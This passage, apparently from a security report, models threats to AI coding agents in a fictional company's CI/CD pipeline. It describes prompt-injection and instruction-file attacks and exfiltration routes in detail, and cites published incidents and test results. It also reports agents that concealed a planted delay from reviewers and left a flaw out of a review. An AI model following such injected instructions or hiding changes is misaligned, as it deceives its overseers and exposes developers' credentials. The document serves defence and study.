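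Cunningham and Dotter (2026) explain in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* that ATLAS covers attacks on AI systems, which traditional security models do not fully capture. A two-year project with industry added more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques and over 20 case studies. ATLAS now has a filter that separates emerging techniques from mature ones. Releases are monthly, so Pellbrook should record the date it consulted the catalogue.

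One ATLAS technique, "Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation", fits Agent A closely. Zenity, a security company that worked with MITRE on the agent techniques, describes an attacker who gets an agent to send data out through a tool with write access. The action looks legitimate, as a comment from Agent A would. ATLAS can also help a team decide where to break an attack path. Sundar (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques*, reports that MITRE mapped incidents involving OpenClaw, an autonomous agent, to find "chokepoint" techniques that attackers rely on. Pellbrook did something similar when it removed links from its map one at a time.

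### Running Agent A through two lists

Pellbrook chose the two OWASP lists for Agent A because one covers the pipeline and the other the agent. The codes in the table come from OWASP.

| What could go wrong | CI/CD list | Agentic list |
|---|---|---|
| Issue text changes what Agent A tries to do | Missed | Agent Goal Hijack (ASI01) |
| Agent A runs a harmful command from a bug report | Partly found: Poisoned Pipeline Execution (CICD-SEC-4) | Unexpected Code Execution (ASI05) |
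| The triage job gives Agent A a credential for the cache | Insufficient Pipeline-Based Access Controls (CICD-SEC-5) | Identity and Privilege Abuse (ASI03) |
| The nightly release runs an altered library | Improper Artifact Integrity Validation (CICD-SEC-9) | Missed |
| A new package reaches the live database without approval | Insufficient Flow Control Mechanisms (CICD-SEC-1) | Missed |
| A developer believes a false comment from Agent A | Missed | Human-Agent Trust Exploitation (ASI09) |
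| Agent A does damage by mistake | Missed | Tool Misuse and Exploitation (ASI02) |
| Agent A pursues a goal that nobody set | Missed | Rogue Agents (ASI10), depending on the wording |

The CI/CD list only partly covers a command placed in a bug report, because security teams usually expect an attacker to poison a pipeline by editing its configuration. Palo Alto Networks' *Direct Poisoned Pipeline Execution*, for example, describes an attacker who can reach the source code system but not the build environment, and who puts malicious commands into the pipeline's configuration. A team would therefore ask who can edit the triage workflow. At Pellbrook only developers can, but an outsider doesn't need to edit that file, because Agent A can turn the text of an issue into a command.

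The agentic list covers the ways into Agent A but not the path from the build cache onward. It does have an entry for Cascading Failures (ASI08), which Resilient Cyber, a newsletter whose author was on the list's review board, quotes as a fault that "propagates across autonomous agents". The nightly release is an ordinary script, not an agent, so a team could easily overlook that entry. With only the agentic list, Pellbrook would know that an outsider can steer Agent A but might conclude that the worst result is a wrong label.

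The entry on trust revealed a link that Pellbrook had left off its map. The developer who describes a bug to Agent B may first read Agent A's comment on the issue. If an outsider has influenced that comment, the developer could unknowingly pass a false diagnosis to Agent B. Pellbrook adds this to the map as a link that depends on a person.

Accounts of the Rogue Agents entry differ on whether it covers misalignment. The definition Resilient Cyber quotes begins with "malicious or compromised AI agents", which might exclude an agent that nobody has attacked. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, the launch post by project leaders Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025), connects the entry with "misalignment, concealment, and self-directed action". Pellbrook should write its own statement for a misaligned agent instead of relying on either wording.

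Pellbrook could not have learned from either list that the triage job can write to the main branch's cache. A team has to read GitHub's documentation to learn this, whichever list it uses.

### Why sources that share a path stay separate

Agent A's shell can read the model API key. Enough requests with that key would use up Pellbrook's monthly allowance, and its agents would stop. At least three sources could cause this:

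- An outsider opens an issue that leads Agent A to send requests in an endless loop.
- A developer reports inconsistent labels. Agent A writes a test that repeats the labelling but makes an error in the condition that should end it.
- Agent A starts extra copies of itself to clear a backlog, although AGENTS.md allows only one run an hour.

Suppose Pellbrook now lets Agent A read only issues written by its own developers. This filter blocks the outsider's issue but does nothing about the faulty test or the extra copies, because neither depends on text from outside. If Pellbrook had recorded all three as "Agent A misuses the API key", it might have marked the threat as solved once the filter was working. The filter would also let through an issue from a thief who has taken over a developer's account.

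Other controls cover different cases. A line in AGENTS.md that requires a limit on repeated tests may prevent the mistake, but it is weak protection against an agent that already ignores the rule about hourly runs. Giving Agent A its own key, with a spending limit that the model vendor enforces, caps the cost in all three cases and keeps the other agents running. Agent A would still stop when it reached the limit.

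The source of an incident also determines how Pellbrook responds. If an outsider caused it, Pellbrook would block the account and look for other issues with similar text. If the cause was a mistake, it would reduce Agent A's permissions and correct the test. If Agent A had deliberately worked around a limit, Pellbrook would need to stop it and examine its earlier runs, including those that appeared normal.

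## Malicious contributors who steer the agent

Anyone with a free GitHub account can write text that Pellbrook's agents will read. Pellbrook can't prevent this without giving up public development, because clinics report bugs in issues and strangers submit fixes in pull requests. A hostile contributor also uses issues and pull requests, but writes text meant to steer the agent rather than inform the developers.

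### Text and instruction files

The simplest way to steer an agent is to put instructions in an issue or pull request. Many workflows copy the title and description into the agent's prompt, next to the developers' instructions. *PromptPwnd* (Daelman, December 2025) describes how the triage workflow in Google's Gemini CLI repository did this. Using a private copy of the repository and test credentials, Daelman opened an issue that began with a complaint about a login button and continued with text posing as an addition to the project's GEMINI.md. The agent followed that text and wrote its credentials into the issue's description, which anyone can read in a public repository. Google fixed the real workflow within four days of the report.

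Google's workflow already kept the issue text in environment variables, the usual way to stop untrusted text from running as shell commands. This did not stop the attack, because the model still read the text.

In the other method, a contributor adds or edits an instruction file (AGENTS.md, CLAUDE.md or GEMINI.md) on a branch and opens a pull request. The reviewing job fetches the proposed version of the repository, and the agent loads the file as if it were guidance from the project's owners before it starts the review. Isbarov and colleagues call this config-file injection. It works before anyone has merged the file, so contributors can instruct the agent that reviews their own changes.

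In one of their tests, Claude left a security flaw out of its review after an attack that needed no shell access or stolen credentials. The pull request added a module to protect a website against forged requests, but the module contained a comparison that could let an attacker work out a secret from small differences in response time. The pull request also added a CLAUDE.md file with a claim that a separate security team reviewed such code and an instruction not to comment on that kind of comparison. Claude reported the flaw when the file was absent.

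At Pellbrook, the instruction-file method threatens the job that comments on incoming pull requests, because that job fetches the proposed files. Agent A's triage job runs on the main branch and loads the AGENTS.md file that Pellbrook has already merged, so an outsider can reach Agent A only through the text of an issue.

### A quick test for exposure

Simon Willison, a software developer and blogger, named three conditions in 2025 that together make an agent dangerous: access to private data (including credentials), exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out. An agent that meets all three can follow a stranger's instruction to find a secret and send it out. Checking for these conditions takes a few minutes per agent, so Pellbrook can do it before any detailed analysis.

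| Agent or job | Private data | Untrusted content | Way to send data out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A, triage | Repository token, model API key | Public issues | Public comments, network access from its shell |
| Comments on pull requests | Repository token, model API key | Pull requests and the files in them | Public comments |
| Agent B | Credentials on its host | None directly, but a developer may repeat a false diagnosis | Public pull requests |
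| Agent C | Cloud role, data in the cloud account | Alerts, if they quote text that users typed | Branches in the public repository |

Agent A and the commenting job meet all three conditions. Agent C's result depends on whether Pellbrook's monitoring system copies user input into alerts, which Pellbrook has to check. If it does, a patient could reach the operations agent by typing instructions into a booking form.

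Removing any one of Willison's conditions blocks theft, but it doesn't stop other attacks. The attacker behind the false CLAUDE.md needed no private data, because the goal was a misleading review. An attacker can also run up the repository owner's bill. Isbarov and colleagues filled a pull request description to GitHub's limit of 65,536 characters and asked for a very long answer. The attempt cost the owner $1.11 when Claude Opus 4.7 complied and $0.32 when it refused, because the owner pays for the input either way. An agent that passes Willison's test therefore still needs a spending limit and some protection against being misled.

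### Clinejection, from an issue to a published package

Cline is an open-source coding assistant that had recently announced 5 million installs. On 21 December 2025 its maintainers added a workflow in which Claude sorted new issues. Rizwan (2026) explains in Cline's own *Post-mortem* that any GitHub user could start the workflow by opening an issue and that the agent had a shell. The agent's repository token could only read code and write to issues, so the workflow looked fairly harmless.

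Adnan Khan (adnanthekhan) noticed the weakness in late December. In a copy of the repository, he wrote an issue title that looked like an error message and included an instruction to install a helper package. The agent installed it in every attempt. Packages can run a script during installation, so the attacker's code started before the model could inspect it.

From there the possible path was the one on Pellbrook's map, through the build cache to the nightly release and its publishing tokens. The real cache entries had to disappear first. Since 20 November 2025 GitHub had deleted old entries as soon as a repository's cache exceeded 10 GB, so an attacker could force them out with junk and save altered ones under the same names. The nightly release's tokens could also publish the normal version of Cline, because the extension marketplaces tie a token to the publisher, and Cline's command-line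 tool used one npm package for both kinds of release. (npm is the main registry for JavaScript packages.)

Khan reported all this on 1 January 2026 through GitHub's private reporting channel and by email. He tried again on 8 and 18 January and 7 February but received only a ticket number. Cline's nightly release failed several times between 31 January and 3 February. The logs contained a trace typical of a cache-poisoning tool that Khan had published, so somebody else had probably altered the cache already.

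On 9 February Khan published his findings. Within 30 minutes Cline removed the vulnerable workflows and began to replace its credentials. The next day an anonymous person emailed Khan, claiming to hold working credentials for npm and OpenVSX, one of the marketplaces. Khan passed this on, and Cline replied on 11 February that it had replaced every publishing credential. But its staff had deleted the wrong npm token. They had checked a management page that listed no active tokens, but that page did not show the exposed one.

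At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February, someone used the surviving token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line tool. Its only addition was a script that installed OpenClaw, a legitimate autonomous agent. Cline published a clean version about eight hours later. The Hacker News (2026) cites a count of roughly 4,000 downloads in that time. The intruder could have used the same token to publish malware, so the harm was small only because of what they chose to install.

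How the intruder got the token remains unconfirmed. The Hacker News describes the path through the issue triager and the cache and says "this is exactly what happened". The two first-hand accounts are more cautious. Khan calls that path the most obvious one but says it is unclear whether the person who altered the cache got in through the triage workflow. Rizwan explains how an attacker could have used the path but does not say that this one did. Clinejection is therefore good evidence that the path was open and that a publishing token leaked, but weaker evidence that a prompt injection caused the leak.

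GitHub's June 2026 cache change would block part of this path at Cline, but not at Pellbrook, because Pellbrook's triage job runs on a schedule. Cline's fixes would help Pellbrook more. Cline stopped using the cache in jobs that hold publishing credentials, and decided that any future triage agent would have read-only access and no shell. It also now tests whether an old credential still works after replacing it.

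### The same weakness in the vendors' own agents

Two sets of findings from 2026 suggest that the problem behind Clinejection extends beyond one careless configuration, because they concern products and repositories run by the companies that build the agents.

In April, the researcher Aonan Guan disclosed an attack he called Comment and Control. According to SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*, he developed it with help from researchers at Johns Hopkins University and confirmed it against Claude Code Security Review, Gemini CLI Action and GitHub Copilot Agent. The name plays on "command and control", the systems attackers use to direct machines they have taken over. Techzine's *AI agents on GitHub leak API keys via prompt injection* explains that the attack uses GitHub as the channel. The attacker puts instructions in a pull request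 title, issue or comment, and needs no server to receive the stolen keys.

In Guan's account, which ThreatCluster reposted, the Gemini agent published its own API key on a public issue. Copilot was better protected because GitHub had added three barriers around the model, but Guan got past all of them. GitHub filtered the environment variables the agent could see, scanned its output for secrets and restricted its network connections with a firewall. A firewall is of limited use here anyway, because an agent that works on GitHub has to be able to write there.

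Elad Meged of Novee Security presented further attacks at the Black Hat conference in August. eSecurity Planet's *Critical Flaws Found in Anthropic, Google, and OpenAI Coding Agents* (2026) reports that Novee tested Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Codex in the vendors' own repositories, and that other organisations could be exposed to the same attacks because the vendors shipped similar default configurations. An attendee's notes on the talk, *Elad Meged (Novee Security)*, trace each attack to the harness, the program around the model that decides which tools the model may use.

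Anthropic had pre-approved some git commands and used 23 checks to catch suspicious ones. One approved command had an innocent-looking option that starts another program, which let an issue's author run code and take the job's secrets. Anthropic then removed general shell access. Meged found that the agent could still read files outside its working folder, because some approved commands were not confined to it. When Anthropic closed the output that leaked those files, he turned to the agent's web tool, which could contact about 98 hosts without approval. One host publishes download counts, and he used them to reveal a secret by having the agent fetch a different file for each character. Anthropic patched the product three times over about three months.

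Google's Gemini CLI harness removed secrets from the process in which the agent ran commands but left them readable in the parent process. By opening one issue, an outsider could steal the secrets and gain write access to a repository with over 100,000 stars. SC Media gives the flaw a severity score of 10, the maximum. Google responded by redesigning Gemini CLI's trust model.

OpenAI's repository had a more careful design that failed for a different reason. One job ran Codex twice in the same folder. A sorting run read an outsider's issue and had no GitHub token. A script checked its answer, and a labelling run, which had a token, then applied the label. But the sorting run could also write an AGENTS.md file, which the labelling run loaded as its own instructions. The script checked only the answer, so it did not detect the file. OpenAI split the job in two, gave each part a separate copy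 of the repository and made the sandbox read-only.

Meged recommends looking for places where one component labels something "safe" and another, more powerful component relies on that label. Pellbrook has such a place in its commenting job, which its developers describe as having no shell, based on their own workflow file. Meged also advises reading the product's defaults, which might include a web tool that nobody at Pellbrook switched on.

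### Comparing text and files on live workflows

These cases show that attacks can work but not how the two methods compare. Isbarov and colleagues tested this on live workflows, because simulated tests can leave out details such as where a runner stores its token. For each run, their framework, GitInject, created a temporary GitHub repository, installed a workflow, submitted a malicious contribution and checked what the agent had done. When the attack was meant to produce a misleading review, a language model judged whether it had succeeded, and the researchers checked that judgment by hand. They ran eleven attack scenarios five times each, on workflows for agents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Cline. At least one high-severity attack worked against each provider.

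The table leaves out the billing attack, which asks the agent only to keep working.

| Model | Text attacks that worked | Instruction-file attacks that worked |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-5 | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
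| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |

Six of the nine models resisted every text attack, but seven complied with both instruction-file attacks. Wording does not explain the difference. The researchers tested the same payloads in a pull request description and in an instruction file on the seven models that complied, and in ten of the 14 comparisons only the file worked. For example, a request for Google's API key failed in every run from the description and succeeded in every run from GEMINI.md. The researchers also had a model rewrite two of the attacks in ten ways each and tested the rewrites on Claude Sonnet 4.5. All 20 worked in CLAUDE.md and failed in the description.

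Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 resisted both instruction-file attacks, although older models from the same companies had complied. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, the most capable Gemini model in the test, complied with both. Two such attacks per model are too few to establish a trend, and all nine models predate the vendors' current flagships. A model with a score of zero may still be vulnerable, because five failed attempts in five runs are statistically compatible with a true success rate as high as 43%, and an outsider can keep trying.

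The attacks also work on other platforms. The researchers wrote similar Claude Code workflows for GitLab, a rival development platform, and Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and tried one token theft and one misleading review. When placed in CLAUDE.md, both attacks succeeded in all five runs on all three platforms. When placed in the description, both always failed on GitHub and GitLab, but on Hugging Face the token theft succeeded in all five runs and the misleading review in one. The researchers suspect that the Hugging Face agent gave the description the same standing as CLAUDE.md, but did not confirm this. A company that moves an agent to another platform should therefore not assume that the agent will resist text attacks equally well there.

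### What the defences stop and what they cost

Isbarov and colleagues then tested defences against the nine attacks that arrive by pull request. They also gave the agents five ordinary review tasks to see how much useful work each defence prevented.

| Defence | Attacks that still worked, of 9 | Ordinary tasks completed, of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 5 |
| Credential persistence off | 6 | 5 |
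| Restricted tools | 5 | 4 |
| Markdown files removed before the review | 3 | 4 |
| Author filter | 0 | 4 |
| Agent may advise but not merge | 9 | 4 |
| Cheap stack: persistence off, restricted tools, Markdown removed | 2 | 4 |
| Cheap stack and author filter | 0 | 3 |

**Credential persistence.** GitHub's standard action for fetching code saves the job's token in a file inside the fetched repository so that later steps can use it. An agent that can read the repository can usually read the token too. Setting `persist-credentials: false` stops the action from saving the token, and it was the only defence that didn't cause any ordinary task to fail. Pellbrook should use it in every job that doesn't need the saved token, whether or not the job contains an agent. The setting doesn't protect the model API key, which the job keeps elsewhere.

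Removing the agent's shell access stopped all the credential thefts in the test, but it also prevented one ordinary task that needed a shell. The billing attack still worked, as did the four misleading reviews, which only required the agent to leave something out. Meged found gaps in Anthropic's lists of permitted tools, so such a list is not complete protection, and the token needs limits too. GMO Flatt Security points out that Claude Code's action uses the powerful token of its GitHub App unless the workflow supplies another. A job that only writes comments should supply a narrower one.

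**Untrusted files.** Removing every Markdown file before the review stops the instruction-file attacks that the researchers tested. It also hides ordinary documentation, so the agent can no longer check whether a change has made the manual out of date. Other formats would remain, since Gemini CLI also loads custom commands from TOML files and Claude Code's action supports custom tools written in Python and TypeScript. The researchers did not test these as attack routes. A sounder rule is to exclude every file that the agent's harness would load as instructions, and to supply AGENTS.md from the main branch instead. Pellbrook would have to review the list of excluded files whenever it updates the agent, because the vendor decides what the harness loads.

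An **author filter** lets only certain people, such as members of the organisation, start the agent. It stopped all nine attacks, but they all came from accounts it excluded, so this result overstates its strength. The filter also prevents outside contributors from getting the automated review. With the cheap stack and the filter together, the agents completed only three of the five ordinary tasks.

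Letting the agent advise but not merge stopped none of the attacks as the researchers defined them, because the agent could still leak a credential or write a misleading review. The restriction is still worth having to reduce harm, since a misleading review alone cannot get code merged.

Pellbrook's commenting job serves outside contributors, so an author filter would defeat its purpose. The cheap stack suits it better, and the job already has no shell. An attacker could still write a description that misleads the review, or carry out the billing attack. Pellbrook can cap the cost by rejecting very long descriptions before they reach the model and by setting a spending limit on the key. It has no equally easy control for misleading reviews, so nobody there should assume a change is safe because the agent didn't flag a problem.

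The table is less informative about Agent A, because the defence test left out attacks that arrive in issues. An author filter would again exclude the people whose reports Agent A is meant to sort. Removing Agent A's shell would block the step that Khan used, but the agent could then no longer test bug reports automatically. Cutting the link between the cache and the nightly release, as Cline has done, still protects the publishing token better.

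### The contributor who can already push

A contributor with write access passes most author filters. Daelman reported in 2025 that, by default, the actions for Claude Code and Codex start only for people with write permission. Claude Code's action also has a setting that opens it to everyone, which Daelman called extremely dangerous. The default is a sensible guard against outsiders, but it doesn't stop a dishonest developer who already has write permission.

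Contributors with write access can also carry out attacks that GitHub's rules block for outsiders. Isbarov and colleagues found one in a workflow that uses Claude to repair failed tests. They added a test whose error message contained instructions disguised as the last steps of the repair. The workflow passed the error log to Claude, which wrote a flawed fix and moved an existing release tag to the new, unreviewed code. This happened in all five runs from the repository owner's account. The workflow never started from an outsider's fork, because GitHub omits information that the workflow needs to start. The researchers therefore excluded the attack from their eleven scenarios, but Pellbrook should keep it in its threat model because its list of threat sources includes people who can push.

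A contributor with push access can often move an unprotected tag without an agent's help. Going through the agent may give them permissions they lack, and the change will be logged under the agent's name. Pellbrook's threat statements for this source should therefore concentrate on jobs that have more permissions than a developer. The test job is one of them, and defences against prompt injection won't close its path to the cloud deployment role because that path doesn't involve a model.

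This contributor can also work more slowly, through instruction files. If a colleague approves a change to AGENTS.md without much thought, it reaches every agent that works from the main branch, and author filters no longer matter because the file now belongs to the project. Isbarov and colleagues similarly note that their own filter does not affect files merged before it is in place.

The change also reaches developers' laptops. Mindgard's *Approve Once, Exploit Forever* describes a developer who approved a project folder months ago, pulls the latest commit and asks the agent to repair a test. The agent then connects to an attacker's server without a prompt or warning, because the earlier approval covers every later change to the folder. Mindgard found this in Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, and reports that the vendors confirmed it as intended behaviour. At Pellbrook, one malicious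 commit could reach 40 developers this way, along with whatever each of them is signed in to.

Pellbrook can treat AGENTS.md and the agents' settings like workflow files, and require approval from someone responsible for the pipeline before either changes. It can also run laptop agents in a container that holds no cloud login. The container also helps against outsiders if a developer asks an agent to look at a stranger's branch.

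### Better models or better workflows

Practitioners have to decide how far to rely on the model to refuse malicious contributors' instructions. If models learn to do this reliably, companies can keep their agents useful and leave most workflows as they are. Otherwise, companies have to design their workflows on the assumption that the agent will sometimes follow those instructions.

The evidence for relying on models to resist attacks comes mainly from comparisons of models in the same product line. GPT-4o mini complied with every text and file attack in the table, GPT-5 only with the file attacks, and GPT-5.4 with none. Claude models show a similar change between Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.7. A model that resists these attacks also protects against misleading reviews, for which the workflow controls are weak or burdensome, without turning any contributor away.

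Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview complied with both file attacks, so a newer, more capable model isn't always more resistant. The text results may also overstate the models' resistance. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 refused every text attack in GitInject, yet Khan got Claude Opus 4.5 to install his package in every attempt. He disguised the request as routine setup work, whereas GitInject's text attacks on Claude mostly made plainly suspicious requests, such as for a token or a list of private repositories. The two tests differ in other ways, but the comparison suggests that a model can refuse a plainly suspicious request and still accept a harmless-looking one with the same result.

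Isbarov and colleagues argue that owners need some channel for giving the agent authoritative instructions. Once the harness loads a stranger's instruction file into that channel, the model has no sure way to tell it from the owner's. The model can still refuse an instruction that looks harmful in itself, which may be what Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 did. But a statement such as "a separate team reviews this code" does not look harmful, because the owners of an honest project might well write it.

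Workflow controls have weaknesses too. Meged repeatedly bypassed Anthropic's fixes, and the set of files a harness loads keeps growing. However, a developer can check that a token is missing from a folder or that a job has no publishing credential, and the result doesn't depend on how an attacker words an issue. The researchers conclude that both the model and the workflow affected their results, and that defenders can't count on the next model to close the gap.

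To prevent credential theft, the evidence favours securing the workflow first, because an agent can't leak a credential it can't access, whichever model the vendor supplies. Removing untrusted instruction files helps prevent misleading reviews, but a review agent still has to read the change and usually its description, so Pellbrook depends partly on the model's judgement. Pellbrook should choose a model that has resisted such attacks in tests on its own workflow, and repeat the tests when the vendor replaces the model.

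## Compromised workflow steps, dependencies and credentials

Even if Pellbrook keeps strangers' text and files away from its agents, attackers can still steal its credentials, because every job runs code that other people maintain. The test job fetches the repository with GitHub's action, scans the Terraform files with Trivy, an open-source security scanner, and installs a few hundred libraries. An attacker can run hostile code in such a job by pointing an action's version tag at different code, publishing a malicious release of a library, altering a cache entry, or editing the workflow file with a stolen developer credential. These attacks don't require a coding agent, but an agent can make them worse because it holds credentials that hostile code can take and reads files and messages that hostile code can write.

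### How attackers turned Trivy against its users

A workflow usually names an action by its repository and a version tag. When the job starts, the runner downloads whichever commit the tag points to. If someone moves the tag, every workflow that uses it will run the new code without any change to its own files.

In March 2026 an attacker did this to the actions for Trivy, which Aqua Security maintains. The break-in had started in February with hackerbot-claw, a GitHub account that opened at least twelve pull requests in ten days. Sharma (2026), in *hackerbot-claw*, lists seven targets, including projects from Microsoft and Datadog. Most of the attacks used well-known weaknesses. Some workflows ran a stranger's code with the main repository's privileges, and others inserted a branch name or filename into a shell command.

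The account described itself as an "autonomous security research agent" running on Claude Opus 4.5. *Active Exploitation of Weak GitHub Actions Configurations*, an Open Source Security Foundation advisory (Robinson, 2026), also calls the campaign autonomous, but the only direct evidence is the account's own claim. The public activity, such as six pull requests to one project in 18 hours, would look much the same if a person had directed the tool.

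Sharma's article gives three different counts of successful attacks: at least four of seven, at least six, and five of seven. The evidence is strongest for Trivy and two other projects, where logs show that the attacker's code ran. For the Microsoft and Datadog projects, Sharma infers execution mainly from steps that took more than two minutes instead of a fraction of a second. At RustPython, the runner began to evaluate the injected command, but an encoding error stopped it. The total is five if the two probable cases count, and six if the partial one does too.

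The seventh target used Claude to review pull requests. The attacker replaced the project's CLAUDE.md with instructions to alter a file, push the change and post a false approval. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused twice and warned the maintainers. Sharma calls this the only defence that worked, but the workflow also limited Claude to a few commands for reading and commenting. Even without the refusals, Claude could have posted the false approval but not pushed anything. The refusals are encouraging because Claude Sonnet 4.5 had followed both instruction-file attacks in GitInject, but the instructions in this attack were obviously malicious.

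The attacker's pull request to Trivy changed a script that installs a compiler. A workflow ran the script with the project's privileges, exposing a personal access token, which carries its owner's permissions. Nineteen minutes later, the attacker used the token to push a commit directly to the repository. They then made the repository private, deleted years of releases and uploaded a suspicious version of Trivy's editor extension to a marketplace.

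Aqua disclosed the incident on 1 March and began to replace its credentials, but did not revoke all the old ones at once. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-33634* (2026), the official vulnerability record, the replacement took a few days, and the attacker could have used a still-valid token to read the new secrets during that time. An Aqua vice president told The Hacker News that attackers "may have been privy to refreshed tokens". Nobody has publicly confirmed which credential the attacker used next.

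On 19 March an attacker moved nearly every version tag of Trivy's main action to malicious commits. Socket, a security company, counted 75 of 76 tags, while OSV lists 76 of 77. Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026) gives 76 in most places and 75 in one. The attacker also moved all seven tags of a second action and used a service account, aqua-bot, to start Trivy's real release automation, which published a malicious version of the scanner.

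The altered action stole credentials first and then ran the normal scan, so users saw the output they expected. On GitHub's own runners, it read secrets from the memory of the program that manages the job, so it also exposed secrets that the workflow had passed only to other steps. Each malicious commit copied the author, dates and message of the commit it replaced.

Aqua says it contained the attack in about three hours, but it treats the main action as having been unsafe for nearly twelve. On 22 March the attacker returned, published two more malicious images and made some of Aqua's internal repositories public. Infosecurity Magazine's *Gheist Attackers Stumble in Attempt to Abuse GitHub Tokens* reports that the security company Wiz identified the March compromise as one source of the stolen tokens used in an autumn campaign.

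The March malware contains a label attributing it to TeamPCP, a criminal group, though Aqua warns that the label could be false. Aqua describes the February and March incidents as one continuing attack. It documents a link between them through credentials, but this does not establish that the same people were behind both.

If Pellbrook's test job had referenced Trivy by version tag, its next run that evening would have given the attacker the cloud deployment role. Agent B increases this exposure because every pull request it opens triggers the test job, including at night.

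### When the agent's own job uses a hijacked action

In May 2026 attackers hijacked issues-helper, an action from the actions-cool project. The Hacker News reports that they moved every existing tag to a commit that read credentials from the runner's memory and sent them to an outside server. They also moved 15 tags of a second action from the same project. Only workflows that named a known-good commit by its full identifier were unaffected.

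An action for handling issues could easily be part of Agent A's triage job. If that action were hijacked, its code would have access to the model API key and the repository token, though a simple labelling script might not need either. The code could also write instructions into an AGENTS.md file before the agent starts. An attacker who wanted to influence Agent A without drawing attention might find a planted instruction more useful than the stolen key, because Agent A's comments would still come from its usual account.

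### Dependencies that instruct the agent

NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* shows what a malicious library can do to a coding agent. The company's security testers put their own malicious library into a small Go program and asked Codex to change the program's greeting. During the build, the library detected that it was running in Codex's environment and wrote an AGENTS.md file.

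The file contained instructions for Codex to add a five-minute delay to the program, not mention it in the pull request, and write a code comment telling other AI tools to leave the delay out of their summaries. Codex followed the instructions. Its internet access was off, but the attack didn't need a connection because the harmful change left the sandbox in an ordinary pull request.

NVIDIA reports that OpenAI acknowledged the finding but concluded that it did not significantly raise the risk beyond that of a compromised dependency. OpenAI is right about access in this demonstration, because the library was already running code in the workspace and could have added the delay itself. A reviewer who read the changed lines would have seen the delay either way.

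But Codex also adapted the change to fit the program and described it misleadingly, which makes a hurried reviewer more likely to miss it. OpenAI's answer is weakest when the agent has permissions that the library lacks. In the flaw that Meged found in OpenAI's own repository, a run without a GitHub token could write instructions for a run that had one. A malicious library in the first run could have done the same. Pellbrook should therefore add an arrow on its map from every library that runs beside an agent to that agent, and treat the agent's permissions as ones the library could use.

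A package can also steer an agent without containing malicious code. Help Net Security's *Mozilla warns of indirect prompt injection risk in AI coding agents* describes a demonstration in which a package fails on first use and displays an error message recommending a setup command. To fix the error, the agent runs the command, which starts a script that fetches the attacker's code from a DNS record (DNS translates names into network addresses) and runs it with the developer's privileges. OpenAI's argument doesn't cover this case well, because the compromise happens when the agent acts on an error message. A developer might run the same command, but when an agent repairs errors automatically, there is no pause in which someone might question the command.

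Automatic updates can bring in a bad release before anyone notices. Valadon (2026) reports that in April, Dependabot, GitHub's update tool, pulled a malicious image of the KICS scanner into one victim's pipeline, where it ran with access to repository secrets. Dependabot isn't a coding agent, but one that updates libraries would have the same problem. Valadon's employer, GitGuardian, recommends a cooldown, which is a wait before accepting new releases. A one-day wait would have avoided both the malicious release of the Trivy scanner and the unauthorised release of Cline, since the maintainers dealt with each within hours. A cooldown also delays urgent security fixes, so Pellbrook needs a way to make exceptions.

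### Caches that carry code between jobs

Clinejection showed how a cache can connect an issue triager to a release job. The first job an attacker enters may contain nothing worth stealing. *Turning Almost Nothing into a Supply Chain Compromise of Angular* (Khan) describes a vulnerable workflow that had a read-only token and used no secrets, but the build cache still gave an attacker a way into other jobs.

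GitHub's cache change of June 2026 closed some of these paths, but not the one from Agent A's scheduled job. An attack can also reach an agent through the cache. If the agent's job restores a cached folder, an altered entry could contain an instruction file or a modified tool for the agent to use. Agent A's job doesn't currently restore the cache, and Pellbrook should keep it that way.

### Stolen credentials that rewrite workflows

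An attacker with a developer's GitHub credential can add a workflow that sends the repository's secrets to a server, without compromising an action or library. In the GhostAction campaign of September 2025, attackers gave such a workflow a name that suggested a security improvement. StepSecurity reports that the attackers stole 3,325 secrets from 817 repositories belonging to 327 users.

Infosecurity Magazine reports a similar campaign in October 2026, in which two accounts pushed a false "security audit" workflow to repositories they could modify, including some that had been inactive for a decade. The new version also searched each repository's full history for cloud and AI-service keys, so it could find keys that developers had deleted from the current files years earlier.

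The largest of these campaigns, wfx-loot, began on 10 November 2026. According to Help Net Security's *Check your GitHub repos*, the security company Aikido counted 4,837 compromised accounts, which opened harmless-looking pull requests in 61,764 repositories to test what the stolen credentials could do. The malicious code ran in more than 1,800 repositories. Cybernews' *Large-scale attack pushes secret-stealing malware to 65K+ GitHub repos* later put that number at about 1,970. Both figures are minimums because they cover only runs that researchers could see.

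The test pull requests came from compromised accounts, but most repositories that received only a test pull request were not compromised by it. The Russian-language *Атака вышла за пределы GitHub* (2026) reports that 8,093 repositories received malicious commits. The attacker edited an existing workflow in 7,309 of them and added a new one in only 16. GitHub advises owners to pay particular attention to added workflow files, but checking only for those would have missed most of this campaign. The attacker also reversed the edits, often within a minute, and deleted the workflow runs and their logs.

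The malware also used the stolen credentials to get into cloud accounts. In Amazon's AWS, it created long-lived keys and could change a role's trust policy, which sets who may use the role, to accept any AWS account. In Microsoft's Azure, it registered the compromised repository's workflows as a trusted way to sign in. Replacing every stolen secret would not undo the trust policy change or the Azure registration. Pellbrook would have to find and remove each one in its cloud account, and its procedure for revoking credentials should include this step.

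Accounts that GhostAction had hit in October were more likely to appear in wfx-loot, and in over 100 repositories the new code went into GhostAction's own workflow files. Aikido still thinks different attackers probably ran the two campaigns. The overlap suggests that many owners had not fully cleaned up after GhostAction.

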